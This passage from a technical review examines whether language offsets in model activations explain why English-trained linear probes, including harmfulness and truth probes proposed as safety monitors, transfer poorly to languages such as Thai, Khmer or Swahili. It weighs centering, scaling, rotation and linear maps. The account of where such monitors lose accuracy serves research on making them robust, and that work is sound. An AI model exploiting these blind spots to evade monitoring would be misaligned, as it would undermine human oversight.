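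They then projected each language's activations onto its own sheet or another language's, and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting words. Perplexity rose only a little with the language's own sheet, which suggests that the sheet contains most of the information needed for prediction, but it rose a lot with another language's sheet.

That harm could arise because the other language's subspace may lie at a different angle or because it passes through a different mean. To separate these causes, Chang and colleagues shifted that subspace, without rotating it, to pass through the first language's mean. In the middle layers, perplexity was then only moderately higher than with the first language's own subspace, so much of the harm had come from the wrong mean. In deeper layers, the mean accounted for most of the harm.

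They also compared the languages' covariance matrices, which record how far activations spread in each direction, regardless of their mean. To make the distances between these matrices easier to interpret, they calculated how much rotation or stretching of a single language's activations would produce the same distance. In layers 6 to 11, the average distance between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than 5 degrees, or to stretching or shrinking by a factor of less than 1.6 along each axis. For Spanish and Chinese in layer 8, it was equivalent to a rotation of 2 degrees or a factor of 1.53. The angle and the factor each express the whole distance, so they are not meant to be combined.

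Chang and colleagues report that, after mean-centering, activations in different languages vary along nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. They caution that their sample may exaggerate this similarity. Of its 88 languages, 52 are Indo-European, only two are African and none is Native American.

To find out what the differences between means encode, they used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the axes that best separate groups. With languages as the groups, activations clustered loosely by language family in the middle layers. In the early layers and the last one, which are closer to the model's input and output, they clustered more by script. Axes computed at layer 8 separated languages in almost the same way in layers 5 to 9. Libovický and colleagues had also found family clusters in multilingual BERT. Grouping its language means by similarity reproduced the known families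 with a score of 82.4 out of 100, compared with 62.1 for a random grouping. Related languages therefore tend to have similar offsets.

The axes along which means differ also carry information about vocabulary. Chang and colleagues repeated the output-switching experiment in XLM-R and found that adding the difference between two language means substantially increased the share of predicted tokens from the target language. Projecting activations onto the target language's subspace had about the same effect. Doing both raised the target-language share from 10% to 47% and cut the source-language share from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% comes from tokens that occur in both languages. The languages' web texts probably differ in topic, so some of these axes may reflect topic rather than language.

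Other information lay along axes that the languages share. Activations for nouns, verbs and adjectives clustered by part of speech, largely regardless of language. The same was true of a token's position in the text. These axes were often perpendicular to the ones that separate languages, although small sets of directions in a 768-dimensional space are likely to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

The offset between languages affects a probe only if the probe uses directions along which the languages' mean activations differ. Training on English alone does nothing to prevent a probe from using directions that separate English from Thai, because the training data contains no Thai.

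### Language clusters in decoder models

BERT and XLM-R read a whole text at once and fill in missing words, whereas most chat models are decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding ones. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) studied LLaMA3-8B, a 32-layer decoder, with 1,000 questions in each of five languages. They plotted the last token's activation at every layer along the two directions of greatest variance. The languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, moved closer together towards the middle layers, and separated again in the final layers. The distances between the language means followed the same pattern.

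The convergence was uneven. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English in all layers, while Japanese and Korean remained some distance from it even in the middle layers. An English probe at a middle layer may therefore need little correction for Dutch and more for Japanese. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B worked best at the middle layers, so centering may have less to correct at the layers people would normally choose.

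Tezuka and Inoue also measured how often questions that are close neighbours in English have translations that are close neighbours in the other language. This overlap peaked in the middle layers. An offset shifts all of a language's questions by the same amount, so it should leave their neighbours about the same. The lower overlap in the early and late layers suggests that the languages differ there in more than their means.

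Their explanation for the movement between clusters also makes an offset plausible. Each neuron in a model's feed-forward blocks adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. A neuron that fired equally strongly for all Japanese text would therefore add a constant offset to its activations.

Tezuka and Inoue looked for neurons that move activations towards the region shared by all languages and switched off the top 1,000, about 0.2% of the total. A sentence and its translation were then hardly more similar than two unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. However, the firing of the top 1,000 neurons can vary from text to text, so the movement they cause need not be the same for every sentence.

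Not every decoder follows this pattern. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares two ways to identify the language of an intermediate activation. The geometric measure fits a cluster to each language's activations and assigns a new activation to the cluster it most resembles. The decoding measure passes the activation through the model's output layer and identifies the language of the resulting words.

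The geometric measure and decoding often gave different results for the same activation. The geometric measure showed languages mixing earlier and gave English less weight, while decoding gave clearer results with a stronger bias towards English. There is no ground truth for an activation's language, so we can't call either measure correct. The geometric measure is more relevant to centering because it depends on where activations lie, and an activation that decodes into English words can still be far from the English mean.

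The geometric results also varied by model. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the languages became harder to distinguish in the early layers and easier again from the middle onwards. In Apertus-8B, they stayed mixed until late in the model. In OLMo-2, they remained distinct in nearly every layer. A middle layer therefore doesn't guarantee a small offset, so the language means are worth comparing at the layer where the probe will run.

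### What differs besides the mean

In layers 6 to 11 of XLM-R, languages can fairly be described as differing mainly by an offset, at least for the mostly Indo-European languages in the sample. That description overstates the role of the offset in multilingual BERT, where a linear map improved retrieval much more than subtracting the means did. It is unproven for decoders, because language clusters converge in the middle layers, which shows that the means get closer but not that languages differ only in their means.

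After centering, activations can still vary a lot along an axis in one language and very little in another. Chang and colleagues infer this from the output-switching experiment, where projecting activations onto the target language's subspace produced more target-language tokens than shifting the mean alone. They suggest that projection helped because it removed variation that is meaningful in the source language but only noise in the target language. Centering doesn't remove this variation, which adds noise to the probe's scores if w gives weight to such an axis.

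A more serious problem for a probe is that the concept direction could be rotated between languages, which can happen even if the two languages have the same mean and spread. Suppose each activation has two numbers. In English, true statements are at (2, 2) and (2, −2), and false ones are at (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). In Thai, after centering, true statements are at (2, 2) and (−2, 2), and false ones are at (2, −2) and (−2, −2). Both languages occupy the same four points, so their means and covariances are identical, but an English probe that reads the first number gets only half of the Thai statements right.

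Chang and colleagues note that the distribution of activations along an axis doesn't show whether the axis encodes the same feature in two languages, so comparing overall shapes can't rule out a mismatch. Their part-of-speech result is more reassuring because it concerns a specific feature, and nouns and verbs separated along the same axes across languages. Truth or harmfulness may not behave the same way, so each concept needs a test with labelled examples in both languages.

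## How much probe accuracy does centering recover?

The most direct evidence for text models comes from Xiao and colleagues, who had labelled examples in every language they tested. In their tabulated results, centering adds as much as 22 points of accuracy in an early layer but only about one point in the layers where probes work best. In experiments on recorded speech, centering closed the cross-lingual gap for some models and did nothing for others. In one of these studies, most of an apparently large gain disappears under a different measure.

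### Probes for false premises, invented names and truth

Xiao and colleagues built three datasets. The first pairs questions that rest on a false premise ("When did Google release ChatGPT?") with versions that don't ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"). Annotators wrote the counterparts in English, GPT-4o translated everything into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. The second contains questions in five languages about real and invented people, places and works, with each language's questions drawn from its own sources. The third contains true and false statements on six topics in eight languages, most of them European. Only the first dataset includes Khmer and Lao.

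Testing each language's probe on all eight languages gives 64 accuracies per layer, of which 8 are in-language and 56 are transfers. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but also included the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Transfer was poor in the bottom layers throughout. It peaked in the middle layers of Llama and slightly later in Qwen, then declined near the output.

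Khmer was the hardest target for probes trained on any language, and the English probe lost ten points on it even at the best layer. But probes trained on Khmer lost relatively little when tested on other languages. A constant offset between English and Khmer activations would not explain this asymmetry, because the offset is the same size in both directions and would hurt transfer about equally each way. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the features that matter for low-resource languages also exist in the activations of high-resource languages, but not the other way round. A simpler explanation is that Khmer questions are harder for any probe, which would lower every score on Khmer without affecting how Khmer probes do on other languages.

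Their plots look more favorable to the offset hypothesis. They pooled the layer-19 activations of the true and false statements from all eight languages, then used linear discriminant analysis to find axes that separate languages, topics and truth values. On these axes, the languages appear side by side with a similar internal arrangement, and a single nearly horizontal plane separates true from false in all of them. The plot for the questions about real and invented names looks similar.

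But the truth axis in these plots was fitted using labels from all eight languages. The plots show that some direction separates true from false in every language. A probe trained on English may well learn a different direction, because its training doesn't favor directions that also work in Thai. We can only determine how well the English direction works in other languages by measuring transfer accuracy.

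### Large gains in early layers, small gains in useful ones

Across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, mean shifting substantially raised transfer accuracy averaged over all eight languages, but accuracy remained below the in-language level. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in orientation and stretching, which a linear map can correct.

The paper gives exact figures for a smaller experiment on false premises in English, Thai and Chinese, apparently with the same model. The gain in the table is the accuracy after subtracting means computed from parallel questions, minus the uncorrected accuracy.

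| Layer | Uncorrected | Means from parallel questions | Gain | Means from non-parallel questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.10% | 75.57% | 22.47 | 71.98% |
| 5 | 66.25% | 78.90% | 12.65 | 77.85% |
| 17 | 85.25% | 86.53% | 1.28 | 86.00% |
| 18 | 86.03% | 86.48% | 0.45 | 86.56% |

Half of the questions have a false premise, so 53% accuracy at layer 4 is barely better than guessing. For a fixed linear probe, mean shifting only moves the threshold, so the entire 22-point gain came from a better threshold. The probe's ranking of Thai and Chinese questions must already have been informative at layer 4, even though its raw accuracy made it look as if it had learned almost nothing that transfers.

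Few people would choose layer 5, however, because the uncorrected probes at layer 18 beat the corrected ones at layer 5 by 7 points. Moving to a better layer improves accuracy far more than centering in a bad one, and finding that layer doesn't require Thai labels. Xiao and colleagues could detect false premises best from the middle to upper-middle layers in every language, so the layer with the highest English accuracy is probably close to the best one for Thai. Representations of different languages are already closer together in those layers, so centering has little offset left to remove.

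The layer chosen for a probe can depend on the harmless examples in the dataset used to choose it. Balani and Panda picked the layer at which a harmfulness probe had its highest English AUROC. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, that was layer 20 when the harmless examples were worded like harmful requests, but layer 3 when they were ordinary instructions. Someone who tunes a monitor on the second, easier set could therefore choose an early layer, where a language offset may be large. The AUROC at layer 3 was still 0.912 in Amharic and higher in the other languages, but AUROC does not measure whether the English threshold would work in those languages.

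The gains at layers 17 and 18 are small, but centering may still have recovered a sizable share of the gap there. The share depends on in-language accuracy, which Xiao and colleagues don't report for these three languages and layers. Since no probe can exceed 100%, centering must have recovered at least 48% of the gap at layer 4, 9% at layer 17 and 3% at layer 18. If the in-language probes reached 88%, the shares would be 47% at layer 17 and 23% at layer 18, though the gaps themselves would be very small. The 0.45-point gain at layer 18 is about five questions in 1,200, which could easily be noise.

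*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, though without a probe. For 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, the study divides the distance between different concepts by the distance between translations of the same concept. A higher ratio means that words group more by meaning and less by language. For pairs of languages with different scripts, per-language centering raised the ratio from 1.15 to 2.60 when the model read single words. When each word appeared in a shared carrier sentence, the ratio was already 2.47 before centering and rose only to 2.94. The shared context had already partly aligned the languages, much as the earlier layers do for a probe at layer 18.

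Subtracting one global mean helped much less with the single words than subtracting each language's own mean, because it leaves the distances between languages unchanged. The overall ratio with a global mean was only 1.76.

### Do the means need parallel data?

In the three-language experiment, the parallel means came from about 480 question pairs in the training data. The non-parallel means came from about 7,000 questions per language in the second dataset, which is about real and invented names. Those questions cover different subjects in each language and were written to test a different concept from the one the probe detects.

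Means computed without translated text still kept 84% of the gain at layer 4 and 92% at layer 5. At layers 17 and 18, the two kinds of mean differ by about half a point or less, too little to say which is better. So a team can center a probe without translating anything, at least if it has text of the right kind. Both datasets consist of short questions, so we can't tell from this result how well a mean from news articles or chat messages would work.

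More text didn't help either. Using fifteen times as many questions made the correction slightly worse in the early layers, which suggests that the difference in content hurt more than the larger sample helped.

The parallel version of the experiment also avoided the class-balance problem, because every false-premise question has a true-premise counterpart in each language. Its gains are therefore closer to the best case than to the gains we would expect from centering a monitor on real traffic.

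### Khmer and Lao

The table doesn't include Khmer or Lao, the two languages for which a simple correction would be most useful. English and Chinese are the languages Qwen handles best, and Thai has far more training text than Lao. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much centering helps in a low-resource language.

The eight-language curves include Khmer and Lao only as part of an average. Khmer is the target in 7 of the 56 transfers, so a gain of 8 points on Khmer alone would raise the average by one point. Gains in the other seven languages could produce the same rise with no improvement for Khmer. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies for individual language pairs before any correction, and for some probes after a linear map, but they report only averages for mean-shifting. Their code and datasets are public, so anyone with the models could compute the missing figures.

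We can still learn about centering from studies that report AUROC without it. A constant shift can't change a fixed linear probe's AUROC within one language, so centering can't recover any AUROC lost in transfer. For example, Balani and Panda's English probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separated harmful prompts from similarly worded harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.964 in Mandarin but only 0.786 in Swahili. Gains from centering in Chinese and Thai may not carry over to Khmer or Lao.

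Factors other than low training volume also limit centering. In *Shared Doubt*, probes trained on French used the activation at the last token of an answer to predict whether Qwen3-8B had answered correctly. On one set of open questions, the French probe's AUROC in Spanish was 0.82, 0.01 below that of a probe trained on Spanish. In Russian it was 0.80, slightly better than the Russian probe. In Japanese, a high-resource language, it was 0.64, which was 0.23 below the Japanese probe. Centering would leave all of that shortfall in place. On a second set of questions, the Japanese shortfall was only 0.07, so the loss depends on the questions as well as the language.

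Centering looks promising for one result in the same study. On the second question set, the French probe's AUROC in Russian was 0.72, which is 0.08 below the Russian probe's. Its calibration error, the average gap between the probe's confidence and the share of answers that are correct, was 0.42, which is 0.28 above the Russian probe's. *Shared Doubt* links poor calibration to differences in how often the model answers correctly. But Qwen3-8B got 27% of the French questions right and 22% of the Russian ones, and a five-point difference seems too small to explain such a large error. An offset along w would push all the Russian confidence scores in one direction, which could produce this combination of tolerable ranking and very poor calibration. Subtracting the language means would be a simple way to test that.

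### Centering speech encoders

Krahn and Fosler-Lussier tested centering on 76 languages, far more than Xiao and colleagues did, using two collections of recordings. In FLEURS, several people read sentences drawn from Wikipedia in 40 languages. The other collection contains New Testament readings in 48 languages, with one speaker per language. The score is the percentage of recordings that the probe places closest to the right English sentence.

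The shared probe was trained on every language except the one being tested, so its training used no transcripts in the test language. Centering still required recordings in that language (about 2,600 per language in FLEURS) to estimate its mean activation.

Centering can improve retrieval scores even though the retrieval probe has no threshold. A true-or-false probe gives each text one score, and an offset shifts all of those scores equally. The retrieval probe gives each recording a separate score for every candidate sentence, and an offset changes those scores by different amounts. Suppose two English sentences have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a recording maps to (0.6, 0.8). The second sentence is closer, so the probe picks it. If the recording's language adds an offset of (0.5, 0), the recording maps to (1.1, 0.8), and the probe picks the first sentence. Removing the offset restores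 the correct order.

The probe applies layer normalization before its linear map, which also affects how much centering helps. Layer normalization subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. A large language offset increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the part of the vector that differs from sentence to sentence. Centering beforehand prevents this by removing the offset, so the improvements in this experiment aren't comparable to the gains in the table for Qwen.

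Centering closed the gap between held-out and single-language probes on FLEURS for two encoders, including w2v-BERT 2.0, which had a large gap. In a check on six languages, w2v-BERT 2.0's probes found the right sentence 44.9% of the time when trained on the test language and 21.9% when that language was left out of training. A language-specific offset seems to have caused most of this loss.

Centering changed very little for most of the other self-supervised encoders, for at least two different reasons. The largest OmniASR encoder, with 7 billion parameters, had no gap on average. Its held-out probes scored 33% and its single-language probes 30%, probably because the shared probe had far more training data. XEUS, an encoder trained on over 4,000 languages, had a gap of 18 points: its single-language probes scored 33% and its held-out probes 15%. Centering barely reduced this gap, so the difference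 between languages in XEUS must be something other than an offset. The gain from centering is nearly the same for both encoders, so it doesn't show that the OmniASR encoder transfers well and XEUS transfers badly.

The encoders fine-tuned to transcribe speech fall in between. The 7-billion-parameter OmniASR model with a language-model decoder scored 82% with single-language probes and 57% with held-out ones. Centering recovered most, but not all, of the lost transfer in these fine-tuned models. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude that fine-tuning makes meaning easier to read but places much of it in language-specific directions. Their centering result seems to contradict the second claim. If the extra meaning lay along different directions in each language, subtracting a constant could not let a shared probe read it. A more natural interpretation is that fine-tuning added meaning along shared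 directions and also moved the languages further apart.

On the Bible recordings, centering improved the held-out probes slightly and brought them closer to a shared probe trained on all the languages, but they stayed far below the single-language probes. Part of that remaining gap probably isn't a transfer failure. WavLM Base+, an encoder trained only on English, averaged 48% on the Bible with single-language probes, compared with 13% on the non-English part of FLEURS. An English-only encoder is unlikely to capture the meaning of scripture that well in dozens of languages. More likely, a probe trained and tested on one narrator can learn how that person pronounces particular words. This inflates single-language accuracy and widens the gap, and no correction should be expected to recover accuracy that depends on one person's voice.

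### A gain that depends on the measure

In *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease*, Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used a simpler probe, logistic regression on frozen activations. They trained it to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using existing recordings of Czech, German and Spanish speakers repeating "pa-ta-ka". In the main experiment, they trained on healthy speakers of all three languages but patients from only two, then tested on the third language.

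With this design, if every Czech speaker in the training data is healthy, the probe can learn to treat sounding Czech as a sign of health. To prevent this, Hernandez and colleagues shifted the activations of the other two languages before training so that their means matched the test language's. They computed each mean from healthy speakers only, so differences in class balance between languages didn't affect the means. A safety monitor could similarly center each language, including English, on the mean activation of its harmless prompts.

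With the HuBERT encoder, centering raised the share of Czech patients the probe detected (sensitivity) from 35% to 93%, and the probe's F1 score from 0.48 to 0.74. But it lowered the share of healthy Czech speakers the probe correctly classified as healthy (specificity) from 98% to 43%. The last two columns of the table below show the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 0.50.

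| Test language | Encoder | Sensitivity before / after | Specificity before / after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | HuBERT | 0.35 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Czech | WavLM | 0.26 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Czech | XLS-R | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| German | HuBERT | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| German | WavLM | 0.28 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
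| German | XLS-R | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | HuBERT | 0.29 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | WavLM | 0.20 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Spanish | XLS-R | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Over the nine rows, the average falls from 0.64 to 0.63. Spanish improves clearly with two encoders, XLS-R gets much worse in Czech and German, and most of the other results hardly change. F1 rose in eight of the nine cases because it counts correctly detected patients but not correctly cleared healthy speakers. With equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers, a probe that labelled everyone ill would have an F1 of 0.67, and all three German F1 scores after the shift are below that (0.61, 0.61 and 0.64).

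The shift did have a practical benefit. Hernandez and colleagues chose thresholds on the training data to detect at least 90% of patients. The probes detected between 20% and 60% without the shift, and between 65% and 93% with it. This could be worth the lost specificity in a screening test, where a missed patient is worse than a false alarm. But a different threshold might have achieved much the same without any shift. Hernandez and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would help to distinguish a better ranking from a better threshold.

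They also trained a linear classifier to identify the language of a recording. Its accuracy fell from 96% to between 29% and 34% after the shift, which is about chance for three languages. They take this as evidence that the shift removes language-dependent structure. As with multilingual BERT, though, this test detects only differences between means. And since each language's recordings came from a different clinical dataset, the shift may also have removed differences in microphones and rooms.

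In a second experiment, the training data included patients who spoke the test language, so the shortcut was much weaker. Shifting the other languages then changed F1 by at most 0.03 in all nine cases.

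## What do scaling and learned linear maps add to centering?

Centering can recover only the accuracy that a fixed probe loses to a misplaced threshold. A correction can improve how an English probe ranks Thai statements only if it also changes the probe's direction. Scaling each dimension, rotating the activations and applying an unrestricted linear map can all do this. The unrestricted map is the most powerful, but when researchers fit it on the probe's own training questions, the result is hard to distinguish from a new probe trained in Thai.

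### What each correction can change

Every correction here has the form hM + c, where h is a target-language activation written as a row of numbers, M is a matrix and c is a vector. A probe with weights w and constant b gives the corrected activation the score

(hM + c)·w + b = h·(Mw) + (c·w + b)

The right-hand side is another linear probe on the original activation, with weights Mw and a new constant. The AUROC within a language can change only if Mw points in a different direction from w. For mean shifting, M is the identity matrix, so Mw = w and the AUROC stays the same.

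In the table, s marks the source language and t the target, μ is a mean, and σ is the vector of standard deviations for each dimension. The counts are for activations with 3,584 dimensions.

| Correction | Formula | Numbers to estimate per language | Data needed | Can it change AUROC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifting | h − μ_t + μ_s | 3,584 | Unlabelled text in each language | No |
| Mean and variance | (h − μ_t) × σ_s/σ_t + μ_s, dimension by dimension | 7,168 | Unlabelled text in each language | Yes |
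| Rotation | (h − μ_t)R + μ_s, where R preserves lengths and angles | About 6.4 million | Usually parallel text | Yes |
| Unrestricted map | hW, for any matrix W | About 12.8 million | Parallel text | Yes |

No linear correction can beat the best linear probe for the target language, because the corrected probe is itself a linear probe for that language. If the model barely encodes truth in Thai, a better map won't help. A monitor with one fixed probe can store just the vector Mw and a constant for each language, instead of the whole matrix.

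### Scaling each dimension

Scaling helps when a dimension is much noisier in the target language than in the source. Suppose an English probe sums two dimensions that are equally informative in English, each with class averages of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. In Thai, the first dimension is unchanged, but the second is pure noise with a standard deviation of 4. Most of the variation in the sum is then noise, and the probe's AUROC on Thai is 0.64. Scaling shrinks the second dimension to its overall spread in English and leaves the first alone, which raises the AUROC to 0.88.

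Scaling can also shrink useful signal, because a dimension may vary a lot in Thai when it separates true from false well. The class-balance problem also returns, since part of a dimension's variance comes from the gap between the classes. For the first number above, the standard deviation is 1.12 in a balanced sample but 0.78 in a sample with 90% positives. Even if the languages were identical, matching standard deviations across two such samples would stretch the dimension by about 43% or shrink it by about 30%, depending on which sample is the target.

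Scaling also doesn't correct every difference in spread. It adjusts each of the 3,584 dimensions separately, so it misses differences along directions that combine several dimensions.

*Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2020) reports the best-known experiment with this correction. Zhao, Eger and colleagues removed means and variances from the last layer of multilingual BERT and XLM-R and tested the result on 19 languages. They compared this with re-alignment, which fine-tunes the whole model on parallel text to bring the activations of translated words closer together.

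One task was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was scoring machine translations by comparing them directly with the original sentences. The table shows the average gains in accuracy points for XNLI and in correlation with human judgments (times 100) for translation scoring.

| Correction | BERT, XNLI | BERT, translation scoring | XLM-R, XNLI | XLM-R, translation scoring |
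|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +27.1 |
| Re-alignment | +5.2 | +7.6 | −0.2 | +11.6 |
| Both | +7.6 | +10.1 | +2.8 | +33.5 |

Normalization helped in all four cases and re-alignment in three, so Zhao and colleagues call normalization the more consistent method, but re-alignment helped far more than normalization with multilingual BERT. The largest gain, 27.1 points, is weak evidence about probes. XLM-R's raw activations gave almost any two words a cosine similarity close to 1, whether or not they were translations, and normalization removed whatever caused this. A linear probe doesn't use cosine similarity, so it wouldn't gain in this way.

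The experiment also can't show what scaling adds to centering, because it never subtracts the means without also scaling. The statistics were computed separately for each token position, from batches of only eight examples. If the gain came from removing language means, larger batches should increase it by estimating those means more accurately, but on XNLI they reduced it. Part of the gain may therefore have come from something else, such as the random noise that small batches add during training.

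In *Normalization of Language Embeddings for Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Aboagye et al. (2022) use a more elaborate normalization that removes what they call each language's structural profile. They report better results on similarity, translation and classification tasks than with centering. A probe in the middle layers of a multilingual model may gain little beyond centering, however. Chang and colleagues found that XLM-R's languages have similar spreads in those layers once their means are removed.

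### Rotation

A rotation can realign a concept direction that is rotated between languages. In the toy example from Ahmad and colleagues, one true Arabic claim is at (−1, 2, 0) after centering. A quarter turn moves it to (2, 1, 0). The English read-out uses only the first number, so it now scores the claim correctly.

The usual way to find the rotation is called orthogonal Procrustes:

1. Run parallel texts through the model and center each language's activations.
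2. Stack the target activations as the rows of a matrix X and their translations, in the same order, as the rows of Y.
3. Look for the rotation R that minimizes the total squared distance between XR and Y. (Reflections also count, since they preserve lengths and angles too.)
4. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a scaling and another rotation. The answer is R = UVᵀ.

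The procedure needs pairs of translated texts but no labels. A rotation is reversible, so it can't delete information, and any improvement must come from moving information into the directions the probe uses.

Ahmad and colleagues used this method in their correction, RoSh, which shifts and rotates the activation at up to three layers before the model gives its true-or-false verdict. They fitted the rotations on 750 claims and tested on 750 others. The table shows the AUROC of the verdicts, averaged over eight models and seven languages other than English.

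| Correction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.786 |
| Shift and rotation fitted on mismatched pairs | 0.621 |
| Random rotation of the same size | 0.658 |

The last two rows show that the gain depends on matching each claim with its own translation. The rotation alone achieved 74% of the full gain, and the shift alone achieved 43%. The shift would not have helped a linear probe that read the corrected layer directly, but it helped here because the later layers are nonlinear.

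With 750 pairs and at least 3,072 dimensions, the data leave much of the rotation undetermined, but choosing a different solution changed the AUROC by less than 0.001. The directions that the 750 claims don't cover made up at most 1.7% of a new claim's activation. The new claims came from the same dataset, so this share could be larger on less similar text.

It is less clear which languages need a rotation. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, studied nine languages in multilingual BERT. Their probe reads grammar rather than a yes-or-no concept. It rotates the activations of the words in a sentence and scales each dimension, so that the distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree:

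distance² = |d ⊙ Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)|²

Here h_i and h_j are the two words' activations as column vectors, V is the rotation, and d holds one scaling factor per dimension (⊙ is elementwise multiplication). An offset between languages cancels in h_i − h_j, so centering can't affect this probe. Centering therefore could not provide any benefit that comes from giving a language its own rotation.

With a separate probe for each language, the predicted distances had an average rank correlation of 0.828 with the real distances. Sharing the scaling factors but giving each language its own rotation left the average unchanged. Sharing the rotation as well did not lower the correlation for Finnish and lowered it by less than 0.01 for French and Spanish, but it lowered it by 0.027 for Arabic, 0.032 for Basque and 0.039 for Chinese. These drops were more closely related to grammatical similarity to English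 than to the amount of training text.

The largest effect appeared in a related probe of word meaning, which predicted how deep a word sits in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For Arabic, sharing one rotation with the other languages lowered the correlation by 0.305, while a separate rotation lowered it by only 0.024. Sharing lowered the correlation even for English, by 0.027, so the rule that languages close to English need no rotation holds better for grammar than for word meaning.

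But these rotations were learned from 4,000 annotated sentences per language, which a low-resource language rarely has. In a second experiment, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a probe on eight languages and used it to parse a ninth. With 100 annotated sentences in the ninth language, the probe attached 60.0% of Slovene words correctly using a separate rotation, compared with 70.5% using the shared one. The separate rotation was also worse for the other four languages tested. With 1,000 sentences, it was better for Chinese, Basque and Slovene but still worse for Finnish and Arabic. Even if a suitable rotation exists, learning it may therefore take more labels than the benefit justifies, unless it can be learned from parallel text.

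Rotations and other fixed maps gave mixed results on XNLI. In *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations* (2020), two rotation methods produced small gains for multilingual BERT in some languages and none in others, while fine-tuning the model on parallel text did better. In *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022), a linear map raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.2% in Hindi and from 68.6% to 70.1% in Chinese, but lowered it from 82.5% to 81.0% in English. Average accuracy over nine languages went from 70.1% to 70.0%.

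### The unrestricted map

Xiao and colleagues looked for the matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y, without requiring W to be a rotation. The solution is W = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of X, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that don't have one. In Qwen2.5-7B, this map nearly closed the gap between transfer and in-language accuracy that remained after mean shifting. They concluded that the map captures geometric relationships between languages rather than overfitting to the training questions.

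The result looks less surprising once we work out what the map does to a probe. By the formula at the start of this section, the corrected probe has the weights

Ww = X⁺(Yw)

Yw lists the English probe's scores, without the constant b, on the English versions of the training questions. Multiplying a list of targets by X⁺ is ordinary least squares. It finds the weights on the Thai activations that best reproduce the targets and, if several sets of weights fit equally well, picks the smallest set. So correcting Thai activations with this map and then applying the English probe is exactly the same as training a Thai probe by least squares to reproduce those scores.

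Xiao and colleagues fitted the map on the same questions they used to train the probes. A probe with 3,584 weights and far fewer training questions can classify nearly all of those questions correctly, so its scores on them mostly reproduce the labels. In effect, the "transferred" probe has been trained on Thai questions with the correct labels, and we should expect it to come close to in-language accuracy whether or not the two languages have a similar geometry.

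Xiao and colleagues tested the map on new questions, but they computed it from questions in the same task. The result is still valid but less useful, because anyone with labelled English questions and their Thai translations can copy the labels across and train a Thai probe directly. The map is useful only if it also works when computed from parallel text unrelated to the probe's task. Xiao and colleagues suggest computing maps from larger parallel corpora, which would test this.

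An easier test is to pair each Thai question with a random English question that has the same label, and refit the map. Accuracy should barely change if the map mainly passes on labels, but fall if it aligns meanings. The mismatched pairs of Ahmad and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they mixed true and false claims.

The derivation may also explain why the unrestricted map did worse than no correction in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues. Their read-out was the model's own output layer, which had not been trained on the 750 claims, so the map had no copied labels to pass on. The map also had to produce activations that the remaining layers could process, whereas a probe needs only one direction to be right. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the failure to the instability of least squares with so few pairs. The pseudo-inverse divides by the amount of variation in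 each direction, so, unlike a rotation, it greatly amplifies noise in directions where the training claims barely vary.

### Why did Khmer probes do better on other languages?

Xiao and colleagues mapped activations from English and other languages onto the Khmer part of the space and scored them with probes trained on Khmer. The probes were more accurate on these mapped activations than on real Khmer activations.

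Their explanation is that the map removes noise. They argue that because a model is trained on little Khmer text, its Khmer activations keep only the most important features, while its English activations also carry details, such as syntax, that the probe doesn't need. Mapping English into the Khmer space would remove those details.

As evidence, they counted the directions that account for 95% of the variance in the test activations. For English, the count fell from 116 before mapping to 87 after. The participation ratio, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions, also fell, from 26.3 to 19.3. For Khmer, the count was 103 and the participation ratio was 15.9.

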